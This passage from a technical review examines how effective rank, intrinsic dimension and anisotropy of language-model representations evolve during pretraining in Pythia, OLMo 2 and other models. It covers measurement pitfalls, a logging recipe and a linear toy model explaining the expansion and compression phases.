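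A held-out sample of the training corpus is the natural choice for following a single run. Comparing Pythia with OLMo requires one shared corpus, because the two families were trained on different data. Prompts that test a particular skill can isolate it, but they also resemble each other. If every prompt has the form "The capital of France is" and only the country varies, the effective rank partly reflects the template. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), a study of text embeddings, found that the level of such measures varied across datasets. So if one model has an effective rank of 300 on one probe set and another has 200 on a different set, this does not show that the first model uses more directions.

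As a control, Cheng and colleagues also shuffled the tokens in each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys syntax and meaning. The same control would suit any training curve. If a curve looks the same on shuffled text, it does not depend on how the model processes sentences.

### Token positions and layers

Li et al. and Cheng et al. take one vector per text, at the last token. In an autoregressive model, only this position has access to the whole text, and the model uses its last-layer vector to predict the next token. Sampling every token instead produces far more data for the same computation. For a probe set of 15,000 sequences of 512 tokens, it yields 7.7 million vectors rather than 15,000.

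The extra vectors from sampling every token add less information than the same number of independent vectors would, because tokens from the same text share most of their context. Razzhigaev and colleagues shuffled their vectors before dividing them into batches to reduce such correlations. Sampling every token also mixes positions that have one word of context with positions that have hundreds. The first token often has massive activations that can dominate the covariance matrix. If leaving it out sharply changes the top-direction share, the earlier value mostly described that token.

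Last-token sampling can collect padding by mistake. Software usually pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have equal length, and code that reads the final position of every row then collects the filler's vectors, many of which are almost identical. TwoNN fails visibly when vectors are identical, because the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero and the ratio of distances is undefined. This also happens at Pythia's embedding layer without padding, because the vector there depends only on the token, so any two texts that end in the same token have the same vector.

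Li and colleagues plot the last layer, after checking that intermediate layers went through the same phases. Razzhigaev and colleagues average the intrinsic dimension over all layers. Averaging reduces noise but can hide a change completely. If the dimension rises from 10 to 14 in one layer while it falls from 14 to 10 in another, the average stays at 12. Layers can also differ greatly at a single step. In one of Billa's eight-layer models, the effective rank on modular arithmetic at its lowest point was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. Recording layers separately is safer, since a researcher can always average them later.

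The last layer also needs a precise definition, because the final normalisation changes the vectors. For many models, the last entry in the Hugging Face library's list of hidden states is the vector after this normalisation, while the earlier entries come straight from the residual stream. A jump between the last two layers at every checkpoint is a sign that the curve mixes normalised and unnormalised vectors.

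### Centring

Before computing the spectral measures, the researcher subtracts the mean activation vector, calculated separately for each layer of each checkpoint. Using a single mean for all checkpoints would leave the drift of the activations' centre in the data. A sign of a missing or outdated mean is that the effective rank mirrors the average cosine. TwoNN needs no centring because shifting all the activations by the same vector does not change the distances between them.

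Centring activations along the wrong axis is harder to notice. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, distinguish two ways of centring a table that has one row per input and one column per coordinate. Subtracting each column's mean moves the centre of the cloud of vectors to the origin, while subtracting each row's mean removes each vector's average over its coordinates. The two generally give different dimensionalities, and the statistics in this literature assume column centring.

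### How many vectors the spectral measures need

The covariance matrix of n centred vectors in d dimensions has at most min(n − 1, d) non-zero eigenvalues, so its effective rank cannot exceed that number for any model. This limit differs greatly between studies of training curves.

| Study | Probe texts | Vectors or texts per reading | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FineWeb, up to 512 tokens | 15,000 sequences for the main curves | last token |
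| Cheng and colleagues | three corpora, 20 tokens | 10,000 sequences per group | last token |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | English Wikipedia | batches of at least 4,096 vectors | not stated |
| Billa, on Pythia | seven sets, six of them skill prompts | 16 to 200 prompts per set | not stated |

Li and colleagues say that about 10,000 samples are generally required. If Billa took one vector per prompt, the smallest prompt set could not give an effective rank above 15 after centring. However, the vertical axis of Billa's Pythia plots runs to 400 and no set has more than 200 prompts, which suggests that each prompt contributed several tokens. Billa's algorithmic experiment used 200 examples per task, and the effective ranks for the hard tasks were mostly below 20, so the limit set by sample size had little influence there.

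A small sample distorts the curve well before it reaches the limit. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

1 / estimate ≈ 1 / inputs + 1 / coordinates + 1 / true value.

The coordinates term drops out when the researcher stores the whole hidden representation instead of only some of its coordinates. The table shows what the remaining two terms give for a model whose true participation ratio doubles from 50 to 100 during training.

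| Vectors | Estimate when the true value is 50 | Estimate when the true value is 100 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 14 | 14% |
| 200 | 40 | 67 | 67% |
| 4,096 | 49 | 98 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99 | 99% |

The rule assumes large samples and vectors of similar length, so the first row is rough. It still shows that using too few vectors can shrink a real rise so much that it might be mistaken for noise. The bias arises because the usual formula averages products over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Chun and colleagues leave those self-pairs out. Their estimator can correct for sampling inputs, coordinates or both, and they report that its estimates stayed constant across sample sizes on a large language model's activations.

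That correction is for the participation ratio, so the effective rank needs a convergence check instead. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 samples recovered more than 95% of the final value for image embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. Thilak and colleagues compared 10,000 samples with 25,600 and judged that 10,000 might be enough. For text embeddings, *From Topology to Retrieval* found that effective rank only began to converge after 10,000 samples.

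Wider models need more vectors for an accurate estimate of effective rank. For n samples from an isotropic Gaussian in d dimensions, with n at least d, random-matrix theory gives an effective rank of about d × exp(−d/2n), whereas the true value is d. With 10,000 vectors, the estimate is 90% of the true value at a width of 2,048 but only 77% at 5,120, the width of the largest Pythia model. Using five vectors per dimension keeps it at 90%. The shortfall is usually smaller for hidden representations because their spectra are steeper than an isotropic Gaussian's. To check whether there are enough vectors, one can recompute the curve from half of them and see whether its turning points move.

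### Why TwoNN underestimates high dimensions

TwoNN assumes that density is locally constant, which is safe only when neighbours are close, and in high dimensions they rarely are. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) notes that the typical distance between neighbours shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of points and d is the dimension. In 20 dimensions, halving that distance takes about a million times as many points. Denti and colleagues state that the sample must grow exponentially with the dimension to fill the space evenly.

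TwoNN's underestimate is modest at low dimension. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) applied it to a 10-dimensional sphere and obtained 9.2 from 625 points and 9.5 from 5,000. The survey also reports that the underestimate grows with dimension. By a rough calculation, in a round Gaussian cloud of 1,000 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 points is still about 93% as far away as a typical point. The neighbourhood therefore covers a large part of the cloud, and TwoNN returns roughly 200. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) accordingly treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds.

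Noise can reverse the direction of the error, making estimates too high. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little added noise. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are about 0.013 apart on average, much less than the noise of 0.05, so the estimator measured the noise. The study discarded its intrinsic-dimension results because the average error exceeded the 50% limit it had set in advance.

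Biased estimates of intrinsic dimension could still be compared if the bias were constant, but Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that it is not. A network layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension of the activations. Yet estimates for many networks, including Pythia 6.9B, rise over the early layers.

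The argument is less decisive for last-token vectors in a language model. Such a vector depends on the previous layer's vectors at all earlier positions, so its dimension could rise as attention brings in context. The proof also compares layers within one network, so it doesn't limit how much the dimension can change between checkpoints. But an underestimate that worsens as the dimension grows would still flatten the top of a training curve, so a peak in intrinsic dimension could be higher and sharper than it looks.

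The sample size therefore has to be identical at every checkpoint. When estimates are averaged over batches, the relevant sample size is that of each batch, because averaging over many batches of 4,096 vectors, as Razzhigaev and colleagues do, reduces the random error but not the bias of a 4,096-point estimate. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes. If the curves from 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 vectors change direction at the same training step, the turning point is unlikely to be an artefact of sampling density.

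### Numerical precision

Researchers often run models in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits, to save memory. Xu found that this failed at Pythia 1B's earliest checkpoints. The study divides a head's attention to a target token by a baseline, its attention elsewhere. Near random initialisation, the baseline values were too small for the 16-bit format, and the ratios became undefined. Xu therefore used 32-bit numbers for Pythia and kept half precision for OLMo and OLMoE, whose first public checkpoints come much later in training.

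That failure involved attention ratios, but half precision can also cause errors in covariances, for a different reason. The largest number it can store is 65,504, so any coordinate above 256 overflows when squared, and massive activations can exceed that. Coordinates below about 0.0002 become zero when squared. Long sums also stall, since adding 1 to 2,048 in this format gives 2,048. Converting the vectors to 32 bits or more before squaring and adding up the products in 64 bits avoids these problems. Changing precision partway through a series of checkpoints could introduce a step in the curve that has nothing to do with training.

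### Spacing the checkpoints

Early in training, a model can change as much in a hundred steps as it later does in tens of thousands, so evenly spaced checkpoints are too sparse at the start. Billa used Pythia's early checkpoints, which were saved at step numbers that double each time, and found that effective rank on the seven probe sets was lowest between about steps 32 and 256. A researcher who used only the checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards would miss this low point.

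Gaps between checkpoints can also hide the order of events. Xu's selection for Pythia 1B jumps from step 512 to step 3,000, and two kinds of attention head both appeared in that gap, so Xu could not tell which came first. The public suite has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 that would narrow this down. Billa's algorithmic runs saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at first, every 500 after step 10,000 and every 2,000 after step 50,000. The collapse happened within the first 200 steps, so even this schedule has few checkpoints that cover it.

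Uneven checkpoint spacing complicates any calculation of lead or lag. A lag of one checkpoint means a single step early in Pythia's training and 1,000 steps later. Billa fitted a smooth curve through the unevenly spaced readings, then repeated the analysis on the evenly spaced part alone and got qualitatively the same results. A simpler test is to delete every second checkpoint and see how far the turning point moves.

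### Measuring during a live run

A developer who is training a model can take readings at any step and need not store every checkpoint. The covariance matrix does not require all the vectors to be in memory at once. As the probe set passes through the model, the program keeps a count n, the sum s of the vectors and the sum G of their outer products (the d × d tables hhᵀ). At the end,

C = G/n − (s/n)(s/n)ᵀ.

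Stored in 64-bit numbers, G takes about 34 megabytes per layer at a width of 2,048 and 210 megabytes at 5,120. When several processors share the probe set, the program adds up their counts and sums. It must reset all three quantities before the next reading, because a running average would blend the covariances of different checkpoints and make every turning point appear later. Collecting vectors from the training batches would save the extra computation, but the texts would then change at every step.

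Li and colleagues note that the computing resources needed for the spectral measures grow with the square of the width. Sampling only a few layers reduces them, since each layer needs its own G. Random projection also reduces them, by multiplying each vector by a fixed random matrix to shorten it to, say, 512 numbers. With so few coordinates, the coordinates term in the rule of Chun and colleagues affects the estimate again. With 10,000 vectors and a true participation ratio of 100, projection to 512 dimensions lowers the estimate from 99 to about 83. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues can remove most of this bias. The projection matrix must be the same at every reading.

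Running the probe set takes little compute compared with training. Sequences of 128 tokens are probably long enough for most purposes, since Cheng and colleagues got very similar results with 20 and 128 tokens. Ten thousand such sequences contain 1.3 million tokens, fewer than Pythia processes in one training step, and running them doesn't require computing gradients. Running the set seventy times would add about 0.03% to the tokens processed in a full Pythia training run.

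TwoNN needs the distances between vectors. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports average times of 76, 303 and 1,243 milliseconds for 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 points. The time roughly quadruples when the sample doubles, so 100,000 points would take about two minutes per layer.

Loss-landscape measures, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, take much more compute. Billa timed several of them on the smallest algorithmic model, which has 405,000 parameters.

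| Measure | What it describes | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | spread of the hidden representations | about 1 second |
| Local learning coefficient | complexity of the loss surface around the current weights | about 11 seconds |
| Gradient covariance rank | diversity of gradients across training examples | about 15 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | sharpest curvature of the loss | about 30 seconds |
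| Fisher effective rank | concentration of the gradients of single examples | about 85 seconds |

Effective rank was still faster to compute than the Hessian eigenvalues on larger models. For 308 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, Billa computed effective rank in about 8 hours and the eigenvalues in about 40 on a single graphics card, or roughly a minute and a half versus eight minutes per checkpoint.

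### A minimal logging recipe

1. Save the token numbers of 10,000 held-out sequences from the training corpus, each exactly 128 tokens long so that none needs padding. Above a width of 2,048, use about five sequences per dimension.
2. Take a reading at initialisation, at every doubling of the step count up to step 64, and four times per doubling after that. Add one at the end of the learning-rate warm-up.
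3. At each reading, collect the last-token vectors from the blocks a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, and from the last block before the final normalisation. Convert them to 32 bits.
4. Accumulate the count, sum and outer products in 64 bits. Store the mean vector, the median vector length and the complete list of eigenvalues, from which anyone can later compute every spectral measure under either definition.
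5. Run TwoNN on the same 10,000 vectors each time, and on fixed subsets of 5,000 and 2,500.
6. Record the step, the number of tokens seen, the loss and the learning rate beside each reading.
7. At one early, one middle and one late step, repeat the reading with a second sample of texts and with a shuffled copy of the first.

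## How effective rank moves during pretraining

In most published curves, a language model's effective rank drops steeply near the start of pretraining, rises for a long stretch and then falls again. Li and colleagues gave the fullest account of this pattern in a peer-reviewed NeurIPS 2025 paper, naming the three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The plainer names collapse, expansion and compression avoid confusion with learning-rate warm-up, which does not end when the collapse does.

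### The three phases in Pythia and OLMo 2

Li and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2. They plotted the effective rank and spectral decay exponent of the last-layer vectors from 15,000 FineWeb sequences.

During the short collapse, effective rank falls steeply and the vectors end up varying mostly along a few directions. During the expansion, effective rank grows two- to threefold as variance spreads into many more directions. During the compression, variance concentrates on the leading directions again and effective rank declines. The decay exponent moves in the opposite direction throughout, as expected if both numbers describe the same spectrum. Meanwhile, the loss of OLMo 2 7B and the size of its gradients fell almost monotonically. Li and colleagues associate the expansion with memorisation of short word sequences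 and the compression with better question answering.

Li and colleagues also looked at text the models generated. Given the opening of a sentence, OLMo 2 7B at step 1,000 kept repeating the same word or phrase. At step 920,000, after almost 3.9 trillion tokens, it wrote mostly coherent prose, although one continuation kept returning to a pirate and his ship. The researchers regard the early repetition as a visible sign of the collapse. A handful of prompts at one early step is weak evidence for that, since a model that has barely begun training would probably write badly whatever its effective rank.

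The pattern also held when Li and colleagues changed the number or length of the sequences. Their error bars come from repeated measurements on different subsets of text. Because they used models that others had trained, they could not repeat any training run with a new random seed. The consistency across model sizes is reassuring, but the Pythia models share their data order and hyperparameters, so they are not independent trials.

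A long run may also go through more than three phases. Late in the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, effective rank expanded and compressed again. That run used about 13 times as many tokens as Pythia's, so Pythia might have gone through further compressions if it had been trained for longer. Li and colleagues raise the possibility of additional rounds but do not explain what would trigger one.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B from several of its pretraining checkpoints and reported that longer pretraining coincided with higher effective rank, which seems to conflict with a final compression. The checkpoints may have fallen within an expansion, or fine-tuning may have changed the effective rank. Either way, a developer cannot assume that effective rank is falling just because a model is near the end of its run.

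### When each phase happens

Billa replicated the collapse using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M and 72 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B, as described in the later version of the preprint, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*. In all three models, effective rank fell by 50 to 90 per cent from its value at initialisation and reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on all seven probe sets. Only one of these sets is ordinary text, 200 sequences from the Pile. The earlier version, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, reported a fall of 50 to 75 per cent by steps 64 to 128 for the two smaller models.

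Steps 32 to 256 cover 67 to 537 million training tokens, or 0.02 to 0.18 per cent of the run. Li and colleagues describe the collapse as coinciding with the rise of the learning rate, but Pythia's learning rate rises for 1,430 steps. With a linear warm-up, it would have reached less than a fifth of its peak by step 256, so effective rank was already recovering before most of the increase had happened. The warm-up might still influence how deep the collapse goes. Testing this would take runs that differ only in the length of the warm-up, and neither study has them. Li and colleagues trained no language models from scratch, and Billa's own small transformers all used 1,000 warm-up steps.

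The collapse in Pythia does not depend on the definition of effective rank. Billa found it using singular values instead of eigenvalues, and on different texts than Li and colleagues used. Billa used the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, while Li and colleagues say only that theirs were trained on the Pile. If theirs were the standard models, the two studies examined separate training runs, which would partly make up for the lack of runs with different seeds.

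The evidence for the compression phase is weaker. In Pythia 2.8B, Billa reports that effective rank on Pile text declined from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000. This 7 per cent fall is small enough that the choice of 200 sequences could matter. The earlier version of the paper described a decline on all seven probe sets between steps 50,000 and 80,000, which the later version does not repeat. Both versions place the decline in the last two thirds of the run, but they do not agree on the step at which it begins.

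When effective rank peaks also depends on the probe set. Billa ran a further test on prompts that ask the model to work out the order of several objects from a list of clues. On these prompts, the 2.8B model's effective rank reached its minimum of 7.8 at step 32, recovered by step 1,000, and then gradually declined over the remaining 142,000 steps. Measured this way, the expansion ends at about step 1,000, tens of thousands of steps earlier than when it is measured on Pile text in the same model. A claim that some ability appeared "at the end of the expansion phase" therefore needs to specify the text used to measure the expansion.

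Another measure of dimension follows a similar pattern. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks a quantity called d_C in Pythia 1.4B, using 96 documents and the later half of the layers. d_C drops sharply, recovers, and falls again late in training, which the paper matches to the effective-rank curve. The paper divides training into two broad stages, which it calls drifting and working, with the boundary between steps 256 and 512.

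| Study | Models | Probe texts | Collapse | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pythia 160M to 12B, OLMo 2 1B and 7B | 15,000 FineWeb sequences | during the learning-rate warm-up | two- to threefold expansion, then compression; further rounds in OLMo 2 7B |
| Billa | Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B | six prompt sets and Pile text | minimum at steps 32 to 256 | partial recovery; on Pile text in 2.8B, a 7% fall from step 100,000 |
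| Billa | Pythia 2.8B | logical-deduction prompts | minimum at step 32 | recovery by step 1,000, then gradual decline |
| *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* | Pythia 1.4B | 96 documents | sharp early drop in d_C | recovery, then a late fall |

OLMo 2's public checkpoints are too sparse early in training to locate the minimum this precisely. Even the 7B model's first checkpoint after initialisation is at about 1 billion tokens, and Pythia had already passed its minimum by that point in its training.

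### The depth of the collapse

How far effective rank falls depends strongly on the probe text and little on model size. Billa found that the minimum in Pythia 2.8B differed by 4 to 22 per cent from that in Pythia 160M for six of the seven probe sets, although the larger model's vectors have more than three times as many coordinates. The ranking of the probe sets also barely changed. Pile text gave the highest effective rank, and arithmetic and in-context-learning prompts the lowest, in all three models and at nearly every checkpoint. This stability would let a developer use a small model to plan when to take readings on a large one. Part of the stability may only reflect how varied the prompts are, since two hundred addition problems resemble one another more than two hundred passages of ordinary text do, whatever the model.

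Billa trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks alone. On modular arithmetic, which asks for the remainder after division by a prime, effective rank fell to a minimum of about 2 in models from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Billa suggests this is because networks can solve such problems by placing numbers around a circle, as earlier research had found, which takes two dimensions. On multiplication, the minimum rose with model size, so this explanation does not extend to every task.

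The depth of the collapse also differs between layers. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in the intermediate layers of their models and concluded that the last layer is enough to track them. Billa found that in the algorithmic models, the layers nearest the output collapsed most in all 32 combinations of task and model size. Once a model had learned modular arithmetic, its middle layers recovered while the last stayed compressed. Measuring only the last layer on such a task would clearly show the collapse but miss most of the recovery.

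Billa's explanation is that the loss is computed at the output, so the layers closest to it receive the strongest training signal and adapt first. An experiment that froze one layer during the first 1,000 steps was inconclusive because the direction of the effect changed with the random seed.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with runs in which the model learned first from artificial material, such as formal logical derivations, and then from ordinary text. Each run used about 109 billion tokens. The overall pattern agreed with that of Li and colleagues, but the timing and size of the shift from expansion to compression varied across layers. The model that began with logic had a much lower effective rank in the middle and later stages of language training. This suggests that the depth of compression depends on training data, including data seen before the ordinary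 text. The evidence is stronger than a comparison of finished public models because the experimenters chose what the model saw first.

### A linear model of why the rank rises and then falls

Li and colleagues propose that the phases follow from three ordinary features of language-model training: the cross-entropy loss, the unequal frequency of tokens, and a hidden width much smaller than the vocabulary. They test this in a model simple enough to analyse, which replaces the transformer with a single linear map from the input to a hidden vector.

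Let F be the matrix with one hidden vector per row and W the unembedding matrix, written here with one column per token. The scores for the next token are then FW. Let A be the matrix of prediction errors. Its entry for example i and token j is the probability that the model gives to token j, minus 1 if j is the correct token. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes the two matrices at the rates

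dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ and dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A.

Each hidden vector moves towards the vector of its correct token and away from the tokens that the model wrongly favours, while the token vectors move in the corresponding way. It follows from these equations that FᵀF and WWᵀ always change by the same amount. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and F and W then have the same singular values σᵢ along matching directions. Each singular value obeys

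dσᵢ/dt = −η gᵢ σᵢ,

where gᵢ measures the prediction error that lies along direction i and is negative while growth in that direction would reduce the loss. A direction that is already strong therefore grows by more than a weak one facing the same error. Li and colleagues call this selection bias.

Under the growth law, if gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage, their shares of the variance would stay fixed, and the effective rank would not change. The spectrum changes shape only because the error is larger along some directions than others, and this difference comes from token frequency. Suppose one token is the correct continuation in 500 of 10,000 contexts and another in 5. Near the start, when the model gives every token about the same probability, the first contributes a hundred times as many errors pulling in a common direction.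 Li and colleagues call this head start for frequent tokens primacy bias. Their theorem limits how fast a singular value can grow, based on the count of the most frequent token. Their evidence for the order in which tokens are learned comes from the simulation.

In the simulation, the vectors of the frequent tokens separate from the rest during the collapse, and the main directions of F and W line up. The model then becomes more confident about these tokens, which spreads the vectors over more of the available space and raises the effective rank. Next, the rare tokens begin to form their own clusters. There are fewer dimensions than tokens, so the rare tokens cannot each have a new direction, and the model reuses existing ones. After about step 200, the largest singular value grows faster than the second largest, and the effective rank falls.

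Effective rank can fall even when no direction shrinks. Suppose two singular values are 2 and 1, giving variances of 4 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.65. If the singular values grow to 3 and 1.2, both variances increase but the effective rank drops to 1.49. Li and colleagues describe the compression phase in real models as contracting the weaker directions, but effective rank could also fall if those directions grew more slowly than the stronger ones. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs the eigenvalues before dividing them by their sum.

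### The controls and their limits

Li and colleagues then changed one ingredient of the toy model at a time.

| Version of the toy model | After the initial collapse |
|---|---|
| Unequal token frequencies, bottleneck, cross-entropy loss | effective rank rises, then falls |
| Uniform frequencies, two examples per token | effective rank keeps rising |
| Almost no bottleneck: three dimensions for four tokens | effective rank keeps rising |
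| Squared-error loss, uniform frequencies | effective rank rises and soon levels off |
| Squared-error loss, unequal frequencies | the same, and the model learns only the most frequent tokens |

These results isolate conditions for the compression phase in the toy model. The collapse and the expansion appear in every version, so unequal frequencies and the bottleneck cannot cause them. The squared-error control is harder to interpret than the others. In the main simulation, compression begins when rare tokens separate, but with squared error they never separated. Cross-entropy may therefore be necessary for compression, or the squared-error run may never have reached the stage at which compression would begin.

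The simulation's scale is another reason for caution. Li and colleagues plot two eigenvalues for the main version, which suggests that its hidden space has two dimensions. The effective rank would then only be able to move between 1 and 2, whereas it reaches several hundred in Pythia 2.8B.

A linear model also has no attention, stacked layers or normalisation, so it cannot form an induction head or be used to test whether one contributes to a change in effective rank. The derivation assumes that the inputs are orthogonal, so that learning from one example does not affect the prediction for another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for language, where texts share words and contexts. The derivation also assumes that F and W start out matched, and it uses plain gradient descent. Pythia and OLMo 2 use AdamW, which rescales the update to every weight by the recent size of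 that weight's gradients, so singular values need not grow in proportion to their size. AdamW also applies weight decay, which is an alternative explanation for a late fall in effective rank.

In the toy model, three common ingredients are therefore enough to produce an expansion followed by a compression. It is not yet known whether transformers compress for the same reason. If they do, compression should weaken when the hidden width increases and the vocabulary stays fixed, and it should disappear in a small transformer trained on artificial text with uniform token frequencies. Li and colleagues did not run either experiment.

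### What a falling effective rank implies

A falling effective rank means the model uses fewer directions, which could suggest that it is discarding information. An ablation by Li and colleagues tests a related assumption, that the directions with the most variance hold most of what the model needs. They either removed the leading eigenvectors of the hidden representations or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 0.25.

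| Model | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.225 | 0.318 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.838 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.232 | 0.324 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.866 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.219 | 0.317 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.884 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.202 | 0.327 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
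| OLMo 2 7B | 0.155 | 0.308 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Without its top 10 directions, Pythia 1B scored 0.849 on SciQ, slightly more than the intact model. With only those 10 it scored 0.225, no better than guessing. Across the six models, removing the top 10 or top 50 directions never changed accuracy by more than 0.011, which is about the size of the sampling error if the test used the standard 1,000 questions. The few directions removed still account for much of the variance. If the spectrum of Pythia 1B followed a power law with α = 1, the top 50 of its 2,048 directions would hold about 55 per cent of it.

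For SciQ, the useful information lies mostly in directions with little variance, so a rise in the top directions' share of the variance is weak evidence of how much the model can do. Effective rank can fall because the top directions have grown or because the tail of the spectrum has shrunk, and only a shrinking tail puts the information needed for SciQ at risk. A researcher who has saved all the eigenvalues can check which happened by dropping the largest 10 or 50 and computing the effective rank of the rest. If the effective rank of the rest holds steady through the compression phase while the full effective rank falls, the top directions account for the change.

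In the ablation, keeping only 10 of 2,048 directions is a far harsher intervention than removing 10, so the two columns are not equivalent tests. The table also doesn't include a result for keeping 10 random directions, which might score near chance too. Li and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one benchmark of short multiple-choice questions. It gives a single result per model instead of one before and one after the peak in effective rank, so it cannot show that the information in the tail survived compression in a particular run.

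The ablation also fits the toy model less well than Li and colleagues suggest. They consider the importance of the tail consistent with their theory. In the toy model, though, F and W share their singular values, so a direction contributes to the scores in proportion to σᵢ², and removing the strongest direction should damage the predictions most. The two could be reconciled if the strongest directions mainly serve very frequent tokens, which matter little when the model is choosing between four scientific terms. But the same theory explains compression by rare tokens being packed into the dominant directions, so removing those directions should still harm the predictions. Repeating the ablation separately on rare and frequent tokens would help to settle this.

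### Runs above 12 billion parameters

Li and colleagues track effective rank in models with up to 12 billion parameters, a limit they attribute to computing resources, and Billa does so in models with up to 2.8 billion. *Logic Before Language* and the phase-diagram paper do not extend this range. The closest result for a larger model is in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which follows the pretraining of models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports an expansion followed by a compression, but it measures information instead of effective rank.

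The paper draws on information bottleneck theory, which describes learning as a trade-off between how much information the hidden representation Z carries about the output Y and how much it retains about the input X. The theory predicts that information about the output rises first (expansion) and information about the input then falls (compression). The 7B and 32B models followed this pattern closely and came near the theoretical optimum. The smallest model completed the expansion but did not approach the best possible compression.

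This makes it more plausible that large models also go through an expansion and a compression, but it does not extend the effective-rank result to 32 billion parameters. A representation can retain less about its input while its variance stays spread over just as many directions, for instance if it merges similar inputs into tight clusters. *Learning is Forgetting* also reports that small models have difficulty compressing, whereas Li and colleagues report a compression phase even in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters. These findings do not contradict each other, because the two papers use "compression" for different measurements.

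Researchers could close the gap without training anything, because Ai2 also publishes intermediate checkpoints for larger OLMo 2 models. The main obstacle is handling the files. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes in half precision, so a hundred checkpoints would take up 6.4 terabytes, and researchers would have to run the probe set through each one. Companies that train much larger models and keep their checkpoints private may also have effective-rank curves.

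## How intrinsic dimension and anisotropy move, and why the measures disagree

Two years before Li and colleagues described three phases in effective rank, Razzhigaev and colleagues reported a simpler pattern for intrinsic dimension. It rose sharply at the start of pretraining, without collapsing first, and declined later. Both groups measured Pythia 2.8B, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the discrepancy.

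### A rise, then a fall

Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked four sizes of Bloom, from 560 million to 7 billion parameters, as well as Pythia 2.8B and TinyLlama 1.1B. Their probe text was enwik8, 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia, from which they removed code, media and HTML tags. At each checkpoint they averaged the TwoNN estimates over all layers. The average rose steeply early in training and fell noticeably later, while performance kept improving.

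Two other neighbour-based estimators gave results that correlated with TwoNN's, so a quirk of TwoNN's formula is an unlikely cause. But all three rely on short distances between sampled points, so sampling too few would probably distort every estimate.

The paper suggests that a model first spreads information over more dimensions and then compresses it into "more compact concepts". The experiment did not test this. A fall in intrinsic dimension means that fewer coordinates are enough to locate a vector among its neighbours, but it doesn't show what those coordinates represent.

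Razzhigaev and colleagues also state that the rise and fall do not correlate with the learning-rate warm-up. The warm-up covers the first 375 million tokens in Bloom, 3 billion in Pythia and 4 billion in TinyLlama, which is about 0.1, 1 and 0.13 per cent of their respective runs. Their conclusion fits Billa's finding that Pythia's effective rank reaches its minimum long before the warm-up ends. But it is based on only three warm-up lengths, in model families that also differ in width, vocabulary and training data.

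The paper does not compare the fall in dimension with the later decay of the learning rate. By the end of training, the rate drops to a tenth of its peak in Pythia and TinyLlama, and to between a twelfth and a thirtieth in Bloom. Smaller weight updates might by themselves lower the dimension of the representations. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the decay.

TinyLlama's intrinsic dimension was higher than Bloom 1.1B's both at its peak and at the end of training, although the two models have similar numbers of parameters. TinyLlama has wider hidden representations (2,048 coordinates against 1,536), a vocabulary about an eighth the size, and roughly nine times as many training tokens. We can't tell from this comparison how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

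### Top-direction share over training and over depth

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the top direction's share of the variance in Bloom 3B and Pythia 2.8B grew during training and then levelled off. This share can grow even while variance spreads into more directions, as it does in the expansion phase. For example, if the top direction has 30 per cent of the variance and 20 others divide the rest equally, the effective rank is 15. If the top direction's share then grows to 40 per cent while the remainder spreads equally over 200 directions, the effective rank rises to 47. Anisotropy, measured by the top direction's share, would have increased even though the higher effective rank indicated an expansion.

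The share also depends on the layer. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared fully trained autoregressive models, including OPT, Llama 2, GPT-2, GPT-J and Falcon, and found that the share follows a bell-shaped curve over depth, peaking in the middle layers. Encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions, have a flatter profile. Measuring only the last layer of an autoregressive model could therefore miss the layers where a single direction dominates most.

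### The mid-layer peak in intrinsic dimension

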